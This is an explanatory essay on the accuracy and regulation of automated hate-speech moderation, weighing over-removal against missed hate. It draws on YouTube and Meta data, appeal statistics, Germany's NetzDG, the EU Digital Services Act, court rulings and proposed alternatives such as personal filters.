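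When the pandemic kept reviewers at home, YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review and accepted that more of the removals would be mistakes. The table shows what followed. The number of removals is from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, the number of appeals is from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter After COVID*, and the success rates are from YouTube.

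| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About half as many as in April–June | About 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The number of appeals and their success rate both doubled, so YouTube must have reinstated about four times as many videos, or roughly 160,000 in the second quarter. Removals had also doubled, so users were appealing about the same share of them as before, a little under 3%. The success rate therefore probably rose because more of the removals were wrong, not merely because users had become more likely to appeal.

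But the figures reflect a lower standard for removal as well as the loss of reviewers. YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdown. The figures are also weak evidence about hate speech, because child safety, spam and nudity accounted for 8.7 million of the removals, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

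To protect users from the extra mistakes, YouTube assigned more resources to handle an expected rise in appeals and stopped issuing strikes for most videos that its software had removed without review. Axios reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views, which is good if the videos were harmful, but also means that only the uploader was likely to notice if YouTube removed one by mistake.

### The limits of reviewers

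The Twitter audit cites a report that moderators at large platforms review 600–800 items a day, which leaves 36–48 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. That is enough time to recognise most slurs and insults, but not to read a thread, look up an unfamiliar expression and work out whether an exception applies. A reviewer with a daily target also has little reason to slow down for a difficult post.

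Park and colleagues asked 80 people to act as moderators for a fictional news site and judge comments from a hate-speech dataset. The participants' accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Professional reviewers may do better, especially on ordinary posts, which are mostly easier to judge than the comments in such datasets. But the result is a reason to doubt any calculation that assumes human reviewers make no errors.

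Reviewers may also defer to the software. They often see a post because a classifier has flagged it, and agreeing takes less effort than working out why the classifier might be wrong. This may explain why Facebook's reviewers agreed with its software about El Sokkari, the user in the leaked documents, but they could also have misread his post for the same reasons the software misclassified it. A platform could test for deference by hiding the classifier's scores and mixing unflagged posts into the queue.

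The way software presents a post may affect how people judge it. HateBuffer, Park and colleagues' tool, hides which group a comment attacks and rewrites offensive expressions in milder words, though reviewers can click to see the original. People who used it rated the comments as less severe than a control group did, but identified hateful comments about as accurately.

HateBuffer was meant to protect moderators' mental health. Park and colleagues cite research linking moderation to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and the strain leads some moderators to quit. In interviews, participants said the tool gave them time to prepare for what they were about to read. Yet they reported no less fatigue or negative emotion than the control group. The task was short, so the study might have missed a benefit that builds up over months.

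Other remedies have had mixed results. Blurring images or showing them in greyscale made moderators feel better without making them less accurate. Pleasant videos during breaks helped people labelling footage of car accidents, but cute and relaxing pictures did not help people moderating sexist and racist text.

Triage can worsen the strain on reviewers by concentrating hate in the queue. At the prevalence in the Twitter audit, a reviewer who read 800 random tweets a day would see about two hateful ones. If the tweets came from the top 3.2% by score, the reviewer would see about 36, and a more accurate classifier would raise that number further. EFF recommends that automation help human moderators rather than replace them, so people would still have to read much of the hate. Letting software delete the most violent posts without human review would spare reviewers the worst of it, but even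 when the audit searched for open calls for killing, most of the results were false alarms.

### Appealing a removal

If the platform still removes the Belgian woman's post, she can appeal and explain that she is Belgian and was repeating her landlord's words, which neither the classifier nor the reviewer knew. EFF argues that users must be able to provide such context and that people should decide appeals promptly. Rerunning the same model on the same text would probably produce the same answer.

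If the platform rejects her appeal and she lives in the European Union, she can go to an independent dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how one of these works. She fills in a form, free of charge, and the Centre checks whether it handles that kind of dispute, then asks the platform for the post. If the platform provides it, the Centre's staff decide whether the removal was consistent with the platform's own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the Centre may decide in her favour by default. A decision takes 65 days on average, and the platform doesn't have to follow it.

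Sometimes the procedure works well. TikTok suspended the account of a user in Romania for hate speech, and the user took the case to the Centre in March 2025. Two months later the Centre received the post behind the suspension and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed the Centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike. But the Centre does not receive consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions, so nobody can calculate how many successful disputes end this way.

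Users win a large share of appeals within the platforms too. The European Commission's reported reversal rate of 30% covers the first two years of the Digital Services Act. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard used the platforms' own reports to calculate a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, across 45.3 million complaints of all kinds. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users complained about, and YouTube reversed 9.6%. Online shops were at the high end, with SHEIN reversing 93.5%, probably because many of its cases were about product listings.

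Very few people take a complaint beyond the platform. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes submitted to outside bodies in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. Of the disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. That is far above the 52% that the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives for the first half of 2025.

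Default decisions may explain much of the difference. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72% of decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 were defaults, which users won because the platform had not supplied the content. The Centre ruled against the platform in 88% of all decisions, but in only 59% of those where its staff could review the content. A high rate that includes defaults is therefore better evidence that platforms failed to cooperate than that they moderated badly.

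For hate speech, the Centre reviewed far more complaints about posts that platforms had left up than about posts they had removed:

| Platform's decision | Hate-speech cases reviewed | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the post | 77 | 35 (45%) |
| Left the post up | 1,433 | 1,006 (70%) |

Both kinds of error are clearly common among the disputes that reach the Centre. The table has about 29 times as many cases of missed hate as of wrongly removed posts, but this ratio doesn't show, even roughly, how often platforms make one mistake relative to the other. Organisations as well as individuals can complain about posts that are still online, and the Centre can follow a link to see those posts, but not ones the platform has removed. Across all policies, platforms failed to supply the content in about two thirds of the removal cases, so many disputes over removed posts ended in default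 and are not in the table.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

If a dispute body overturns 45% of the removals it reviews, the platform has not necessarily made a mistake in 45% of its removals. The rate covers only decisions that someone challenged, and people whose posts broke no rule may be more likely to appeal. The two invented platforms below have the same number of appeals and the same reversal rate, and both decide every appeal correctly:

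| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 1,200 (12% of them) | 1,200 (3%) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 1,800 (2%) | 1,800 (3%) |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes, but an outsider who saw only the appeal figures could not tell the two apart. YouTube's figures for spring 2020 leave almost as much uncertainty. It reinstated roughly 160,000 videos, about 1.4% of those it had removed. The error rate could be anywhere from 1.4%, if every removal that nobody appealed was correct, to over 98%, if every one of them was wrong. Neither extreme is plausible, but the appeal figures alone can't narrow the range.

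People may fail to appeal because they don't know they can, don't care enough about one comment, or assume nobody will read the appeal. Appealing can also lead to a penalty. According to Maynard, YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions in the second half of 2025 for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. Some of those users were no doubt abusing the system, but the risk of suspension could also discourage someone with a good case.

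A platform can also lower its reversal rate by deciding appeals more strictly, without making fewer mistakes. YouTube's 9.6% could mean that its removals are unusually accurate, that it receives many unfounded complaints or that it is reluctant to reverse its decisions. Its rate for spring 2020 was 50%, but that figure covered videos worldwide, while the 9.6% covers complaints in the EU, so the drop does not measure improvement.

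To find its real error rate, a platform would have to recheck a random sample of its removals, including those that nobody appealed. To estimate how much hate speech it had missed, it would also need to check a separate sample of posts it left up. Reviewers would need more than 36 seconds per post and enough of the conversation to recognise when someone is quoting another person, such as a woman repeating what her landlord said.

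## What laws and platform policies require

A platform has little financial reason to pay to recheck a random sample of removals if the law fines it only for the hate speech it misses. Suppose software estimates a 10% chance that a post is illegal. Suppose also that leaving up an illegal post costs the platform €10 in expected fines, wrongly deleting a legal one costs €0.10 in lost goodwill, and a human check costs €0.20.

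Leaving the post up would then cost €1 on average (10% of €10), a human check €0.20 and automatic deletion €0.09 (90% of €0.10). Deleting the post unread is cheapest, even though the post is probably legal. If a wrongful deletion cost €1 instead, automatic deletion would cost €0.90 on average and a human check would be cheapest. Short deadlines also favour deletion, because the platform has to keep enough reviewers on duty to meet them.

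In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a law that would have given platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech. The Council thought the deadline and penalties would encourage platforms to remove reported posts whether or not they were illegal.

The example leaves out a commercial reason to keep hateful posts. According to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the 2026 audit of Twitter, divisive content often increases engagement, so a fine might only offset the money a platform makes from such content. Determining whether a particular law causes over-removal therefore requires evidence.

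### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

The most studied case is Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which came into full force in January 2018. It covered social networks with more than 2 million users in Germany. *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (Tworek and Leerssen, 2019) explains that the act created no new speech offences but made platforms enforce 22 existing ones, including incitement to hatred and insult. After a complaint, a platform had 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" content and seven days to remove other illegal content. Fines could reach €50 million.

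HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, pointed out that platforms faced no legal consequences for removing more than the law required. The law also gave users no clear way to appeal until Germany added an appeal procedure in 2021.

Platforms rejected most complaints, although critics had predicted that they would grant most of them. Counter Extremism Project (2019) found that Facebook removed 21.2% of the items reported under the law and Twitter 10.8%, and concluded that the law had not led platforms to "take down, ask later". Removal rates were still low four years later, in the first half of 2022. HateAid's *Are you affected by online hate?* gives 14.3% for Twitter, and its figures for Facebook work out at about 13%.

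A low removal rate doesn't rule out over-removal. If users report 100 posts, five of which are illegal, and the platform removes 15, its removal rate is 15%, but at least ten of the removed posts were legal. The figures also cover only posts reported under NetzDG, so they leave out anything that software deleted before a user complained.

The reports are also hard to compare. Facebook received less than a hundredth as many complaints as YouTube or Twitter in the first half of 2018, because users had to click through several pages to find its form. Platforms checked complaints against their own rules first, and Tworek and Leerssen report that most removals seem to have been for breaking those rules. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* concluded that the reports gave no factual basis for reassessing or copying the law. In its 2020 evaluation, the German government also said it lacked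 the data to judge the quality of platforms' decisions, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*.

### The study of deleted comments

The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) examined comments deleted from 20 large media and political pages or channels in each of France, Germany and Sweden, half on Facebook and half on YouTube. For two weeks in each country in the summer of 2023, software recorded the comments every eight to ten minutes and noted which ones were gone. Of about 1.28 million comments, 43,497 disappeared. Legal experts then judged whether a random sample of these broke national law.

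| | Comments that disappeared | Share of those that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |

The study suggests that Germany's high shares could be due to platforms removing too much to avoid fines under NetzDG, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. One of the deleted Swedish comments was a woman's account of giving birth without an anaesthetic, and she may have removed it herself because she no longer wanted to share it.

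"Legal" is also a much broader category than "wrongly removed", because it includes spam, unintelligible comments and hate speech that breaks a platform's rules but not the law. More than half of the deleted comments were ordinary opinions that attacked nobody, and their removal is more worrying.

Comparing the countries doesn't isolate the effect of NetzDG either. German YouTube channels lost the largest share of comments, as one would expect if the law caused over-removal, but German Facebook pages lost about half the share that French pages did. National laws also differ, and riots over a police killing dominated part of the French sample.

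The study's suggestion that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal is the claim least supported by its data. The experts looked only at comments that had disappeared, so they could not know how many illegal ones were still up. To compare the two errors, they would also have needed a sample of surviving comments.

### Did NetzDG reduce hate?

The best evidence that NetzDG worked comes from *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024). The study used Perspective to score tweets about refugees before and after the law took effect, and compared users who had been especially toxic beforehand with other users. Toxicity fell by 19% among the most toxic quarter of users and by about 5% among followers of the far-right party AfD.

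The 19% is probably too high, because the researchers chose those users for the unusually high scores of their earlier tweets, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average anyway. Choosing users because they follow the AfD largely avoids that problem, so the 5% is more reliable. Both figures come from tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them, so they reflect both removals and changes in what people wrote.

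Jiménez Durán and colleagues also found that attacks on refugees fell by 1% more for each standard deviation increase in a municipality's number of AfD Facebook followers per head. The effect was twice as large for attacks with several perpetrators as for attacks with one, while attitudes towards refugees did not change. This fits the explanation that the law made attacks harder to coordinate online. In a separate comparison with a weighted average of other countries, the law was associated with roughly 250 fewer hate crimes a year in Germany.

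None of this measures how much legitimate speech Germany lost. The researchers say a full assessment would have to include any harm to free expression, which is harder to measure. A toxicity score would also fall if people stopped describing the abuse they had received.

The Twitter audit, however, found that in its 2022 data Twitter removed hateful German tweets no more often than hateful tweets in languages without a comparable law. The random German sample contained only about 75 hateful tweets, and the annotators applied Twitter's policy, not German law, so the audit could have missed a modest effect. The researchers suggest that the fines may have targeted the wrong failures. Germany fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints and Telegram about €5.1 million in 2022, mostly for lacking a way to report illegal content. If platforms did not expect a fine for leaving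 up an individual post, they had less reason to delete doubtful ones.

Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, still argues that tight deadlines, unclear law and reliance on AI contribute to excessive removal. She works for The Future of Free Speech, so her paper and that organization's study are not entirely independent. The incentive she describes is real, but the evidence doesn't show whether NetzDG caused over-removal on a large scale.

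### The Digital Services Act and one deleted post

The EU's Digital Services Act largely replaced NetzDG in 2024. It sets no 24-hour deadline for removal, and it forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users' posts. Some time pressure remains, because platforms that sign the EU's hate-speech code promise to try to review at least two thirds of the reports from designated monitoring groups within 24 hours. This deadline is less risky than a deadline for deletion because it applies only to reviewing reports.

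The Act also regulates what a platform does after a removal. Suppose the Belgian woman lives in the EU, and software deletes her post about her landlord before anyone reads it. The Act does not prohibit this, but it gives her several rights and requires the platform to publish information about its software.

| Article | What the platform has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Tell her which rule she supposedly broke, whether software found the post or made the decision, and how to challenge it | The notice need not give the score or the words that raised it |
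| 20 | Accept a free complaint for at least six months, and not decide it solely by automated means | A reviewer may spend only seconds on it or defer to the software |
| 21 | Engage with a certified outside dispute body if she goes to one | The platform does not have to follow the decision |
| 15 | Publish indicators of its software's accuracy and possible error rate | An average can hide frequent mistakes on posts like hers |

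The first three of these articles can help her only after the platform has removed the post. They address over-removal by making mistakes easier to notice and reverse. Article 20 also covers people whose reports of hate speech the platform has rejected. The high reversal rates on appeal suggest that the complaint procedure corrects mistakes, although they don't measure how many remain.

Article 17's disclosure requirement also applies when a platform demotes a post without deleting it, which few users would otherwise notice. But disclosure only helps if it is accurate, and Facebook and Instagram have previously left their fully automated actions out of the EU's database.

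Article 15 could do the most to reveal both errors, because it is the only one of the four that requires platforms to publish indicators of how often their software is wrong. The largest platforms must report accuracy for each official EU language. Their reports would therefore reveal a classifier's failure in Maltese, but might miss failures in unofficial languages such as Arabic or Turkish.

The Act doesn't specify how to calculate accuracy. Suppose software deletes 100,000 posts, 20,000 of them wrongly, and the platform reverses 2,000 deletions after appeals. If the platform counted only successful appeals, it could report an error rate of 2%, while rechecking a random sample of deletions would find about 20%. Platforms have had to use common reporting templates for data since July 2025, but they can still calculate the figures differently.

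### Enforcement by December 2026

A platform can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, including its rules on giving reasons for removals and handling complaints. The Act is more balanced than NetzDG in this respect, because a platform can be fined for mistreating someone whose post it removed. How much this changes a platform's incentives depends on what the European Commission enforces.

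The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million for breaches of transparency duties, including misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In May 2026 it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million over illegal products. Neither fine was for wrongly removing posts. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate (Sarah K, 2026), describes a year dominated by children's safety and addictive design.

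In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not seem to let users explain an appeal or provide evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Under such a process, the Belgian woman could have appealed but could not have told the reviewer that she was Belgian and was quoting her landlord.

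Meta has since agreed to change this. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made the company's promises binding and gave it four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will have a text box for their explanation and will be able to attach up to three files. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, so the agreement addresses missed hate as well as wrongful removal. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* presents the changes as giving users the accessible procedures the Act already required.

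It is too early to say whether these changes will work. Easier reporting may bring in more false reports as well as more real ones. A text box is useful only if reviewers have time to read what users write in it. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (roughly, "Meta makes superficial improvements"), notes that the agreement leaves other problems unsolved, such as unjustified account suspensions.

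A user can win a ruling from an outside dispute-settlement body and still not get their post restored or a hateful post removed. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only "a handful" of cases from civil-society groups in which platforms had acted on its rulings, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*.

Most recently, on 3 December, the European Commission objected that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It suggested better training for reviewers and "effective proactive and reactive measures" to detect scams. These demands are sensible, and scams are easier to define than hate speech, but pressure to find more bad content is likely to increase the use of automated detection. Participants in a discussion described in the Global Network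 Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* also warned that AI tools could become bargaining chips between companies and governments.

### The EU court's test for upload filters

In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a law can require platforms to filter uploads. Under Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive (unrelated to Article 17 of the Digital Services Act), a platform can be liable for works that users upload without permission unless it has made best efforts to block works that copyright holders have identified. Poland asked the Court to annul that requirement, arguing that it threatened free expression.

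In case C-401/19, the Court agreed that large platforms would have to use automatic filters and that this restricted expression, but it upheld the requirement because of its safeguards. Copyright holders must first give the platform the relevant information. Users must remain free to upload lawful material, including quotations and parodies. The law can't require platforms to block material if they would have to independently assess whether it was unlawful.

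The Court said that a filter would be incompatible with free expression if it might block lawful posts because it did not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. The directive also gives users a complaint procedure, but the Court treated this as an additional safeguard, so a platform can't block posts carelessly and rely on users to appeal.

The judgment gave no error rate for "adequately", and whether a hate-speech filter seems adequate depends heavily on the measure used. Suppose a law banned the same posts as the platform's rules and required platforms to use the invented classifier that catches 90% of hate speech and wrongly flags 1% of other posts. About four in five of the posts it blocked would be lawful, which is hard to reconcile with the judgment, even though letting through 99% of lawful posts sounds adequate.

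The rule on independent assessment is a bigger obstacle. For copyright, a platform can compare an upload with a song supplied by its owner. Nobody can supply a complete set of illegal hate speech for comparison, and whether a new post is illegal often depends on its purpose and audience. If an authority gave platforms a list containing "Belgians are cockroaches", a filter could easily find those words, but someone would still have to work out why the writer had used them.

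Automated removal is more promising for copies of posts that a court has already found illegal. In 2019, in a case brought by the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, the same Court allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove identical or nearly identical versions of a post found defamatory, provided the platform does not have to assess the differences itself. A similar order could work for exact copies of a hateful video, although a journalist might repost the video to report on it.

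A compulsory filter for new text probably can't pass the test with the classifiers researchers have been able to examine. A language model that recognises quotations more reliably would come closer, but it would still lack facts outside the post. The judgment limits what governments can require, but it does not directly bind platforms that filter under their own rules. Since 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforce platforms' own terms, the judgment does not directly cover most automatic removals of hate speech.

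### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act is closer to the European approach. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess the risk of illegal content, including posts that stir up racial or religious hatred, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. They must treat a post as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer that it is, taking into account the author's apparent state of mind and any likely defence. Software could not easily make that inference from the Belgian woman's two sentences.

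The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Platforms must also consider users' freedom of expression and handle complaints about wrongful removal, so on paper the Act covers both errors. By the Twitter audit's estimate, preventing most exposure to hate in English would cost far less than the maximum fine, but the maximum deters companies only if they expect Ofcom to impose fines close to it. Meta has already gone to the High Court to challenge how Ofcom calculates penalties.

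Ofcom has been cautious about requiring automated detection. Its first codes of practice, from December 2024, recommended matching against known child-abuse images and links. In June 2025 it proposed wider use of detection software, mainly for child abuse, fraud and the encouragement of suicide rather than hate speech, and only where accurate and unbiased technology was available. A platform can still choose to meet its general duties by deleting more posts automatically. Jiménez Durán and colleagues measured NetzDG's effect on hate speech, but nobody has yet done the same for the Act.

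In the United States, the First Amendment protects hate speech unless it falls into a narrow exception, such as a true threat or incitement to imminent lawless action. The government almost certainly could not punish someone for writing "Belgians are cockroaches." A federal law, Section 230, also shields platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and over what the platforms remove in good faith.

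Platforms also have constitutional rights. In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate political views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform's choices about which posts to include in its main feed are generally protected expression, and that a state cannot override them just to get a better balance of views.

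Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether any person makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI system to remove "hateful" content and the system determines on its own what counts as hateful. The Court did not need to answer that question. If a later court finds that no person does, full automation could weaken a platform's constitutional defence, which would give companies a legal reason to keep people involved.

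| | Penalty for missing hate speech | Penalty for wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|
| NetzDG | Up to €50 million for systematic failure | None |
| Digital Services Act | Up to 6% of turnover for failing in its duties | The same, but for bad procedures more than for individual mistakes |
| Online Safety Act | Up to 10% of revenue for failing in its duties | The same, again mainly for bad procedures |
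| United States | Usually none | Usually none |

American law does little about either hate speech that platforms leave up or legitimate speech that they remove. It doesn't give platforms the incentive to delete that worried critics of Germany's NetzDG, but a user whose post is wrongly removed usually has no legal remedy. Even requiring transparency is difficult. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, because it found that those parts probably violated the platforms' right not to speak.

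### Voluntary principles

Where no law applies, campaigners have tried to persuade companies to adopt common standards. Human-rights groups and academics published the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 and revised them in 2021. As EFF quotes them, companies should use automation to remove content only when they have "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. This is a good rule against over-removal, but it is hard to enforce because it sets no numerical threshold. A company could decide that 90% precision on a test set that is half hate speech is enough, although precision would be far lower on its own platform, where hate speech is much rarer.

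Facebook, Google, Twitter and other large companies endorsed the first version, but EFF complains that many safeguards are still missing, which suggests that the endorsements changed little.

In July 2026 EFF published eight recommendations by York and McSherry that build on the principles. They want companies to provide human review and prompt appeals, audit their software for bias, especially in less-resourced languages and conflict zones, and hold outside suppliers to the same standards. Such audits could reveal both errors. York and McSherry also want lawmakers to avoid laws that require automated moderation "effectively or explicitly". A law can effectively require it without mentioning software, by setting a deadline that only software can meet.

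The research on triage and the audits of commercial services support parts of this list, but nobody has tested whether companies that follow all of it make fewer mistakes.

Meta's Oversight Board also invited public comments in 2026 on the use of large language models in moderation. CyberWell, a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which concentrates on hate speech that moderation misses. It describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" and a juice-box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", but a model that read only the text might not flag it.

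CyberWell accepts that language models could review more posts and explain decisions better, but wants human oversight and more consistent enforcement against accounts with large followings. Its submission is useful as a set of hard cases for testing. The consultation produces no error rates. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its general recommendations.

### Meta's decision to act on fewer posts

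Meta addressed over-removal more directly on 7 January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes. Meta decided to use automated scanning mainly for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and to wait for user reports before acting on less serious ones. It also said it would require more confidence before removing a post and stop most automatic demotions. It loosened its hate-speech rule the same day.

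Raising the threshold should reduce wrongful removals, and Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Such a drop means fewer people wrongly lose posts, but the number of mistakes also falls when a company removes fewer posts overall. If a company goes from 1,000 removals with 100 mistakes to 500 removals with 50, it has halved its mistakes, but its precision is still 90%.

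Precision may have improved too. Kaplan's estimate implies a precision of 80–90%, and Meta reported about 91% for Facebook in the first half of 2026. But the two figures may not measure the same thing, and neither is specific to hate speech. A looser rule also changes which removals count as mistakes.

Relying on user reports probably means missing more hate speech, though the evidence, such as the campaign group's claim that hateful comments have quadrupled, is disputed. It also shifts work onto users, often the people under attack. Users reported the Squidward meme about the Holocaust six times without getting it removed, so waiting for reports works only if the platform handles them well.

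The Twitter audit argues that companies have cut human review in the name of free expression, and that these cuts protect neither users nor free expression. That criticism applies more to Meta's later replacement of reviewers with language models than to the higher threshold for automatic deletion, because deleting fewer posts automatically protects some legitimate speech, even if it leaves more hate online.

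### Alternatives to removal

A platform can avoid some of this trade-off by choosing a milder response than removal, most commonly reducing a post's visibility so that fewer people see it. Authors whose posts are wrongly flagged then lose less, but hate speech that the classifier correctly identifies can still do some harm.

There is little evidence that reducing the visibility of posts works. Twitter's policy in 2022 included this measure, but the audit found no sign that the platform had limited the reach of the most severe hate. Violent hateful tweets got no less early engagement than comparable tweets. The researchers had no data on views and looked only at the first ten minutes, so they might have missed later demotions. On Facebook, hiding comments had little effect on later rule-breaking.

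Platforms could also let users choose their own filters. Luther and colleagues cite a survey of 984 American adults, who preferred such tools to removal by the platform. These filters make over-removal much less serious, because a mistake hides a post from one reader instead of everyone. Users can also supply context that the platform lacks, for example by allowing a slur that their friends use affectionately.

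To find out what such tools should do, Luther and colleagues surveyed 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech. Over three rounds, each building on the group's earlier answers, the activists rated possible features and added their own. They most wanted filters for conversations, such as comment threads, and for algorithmic feeds. In every setting, they wanted to see what a filter had done and be able to undo it. They more often wanted to enter the words to be filtered themselves in conversations, where they knew what sort of abuse to expect, while in feeds they preferred automatic filters that needed little setup.

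This shows what one group of targets wants, but the researchers told participants not to worry about technical feasibility, so it doesn't show whether the filters would catch hate. Twitch's AutoMod, which streamers adjust themselves, missed most hateful messages in testing, so a user's own filter may be no better than the classifier behind it. Britain's Online Safety Act nevertheless provides for the largest platforms to offer adults tools that reduce how much hateful content they see.

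Personal filters also don't change what other people read, so they work better against insults than against incitement. The German evidence suggests that NetzDG reduced attacks on refugees by making them harder to coordinate. If so, a refugee's own filter would not have had the same effect, because the attackers could still have read each other's posts.

A newer idea is to rewrite hateful posts instead of removing them. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) suggests that language models could soften hateful expressions, reducing toxicity while distorting debate less than removal does. This might work for a political argument that contains a slur, especially if the author approved the new wording. It would be a poor remedy for the Belgian woman, because if software changed her post to "My landlord told me he dislikes Belgians", readers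 would no longer know what he had said to her.
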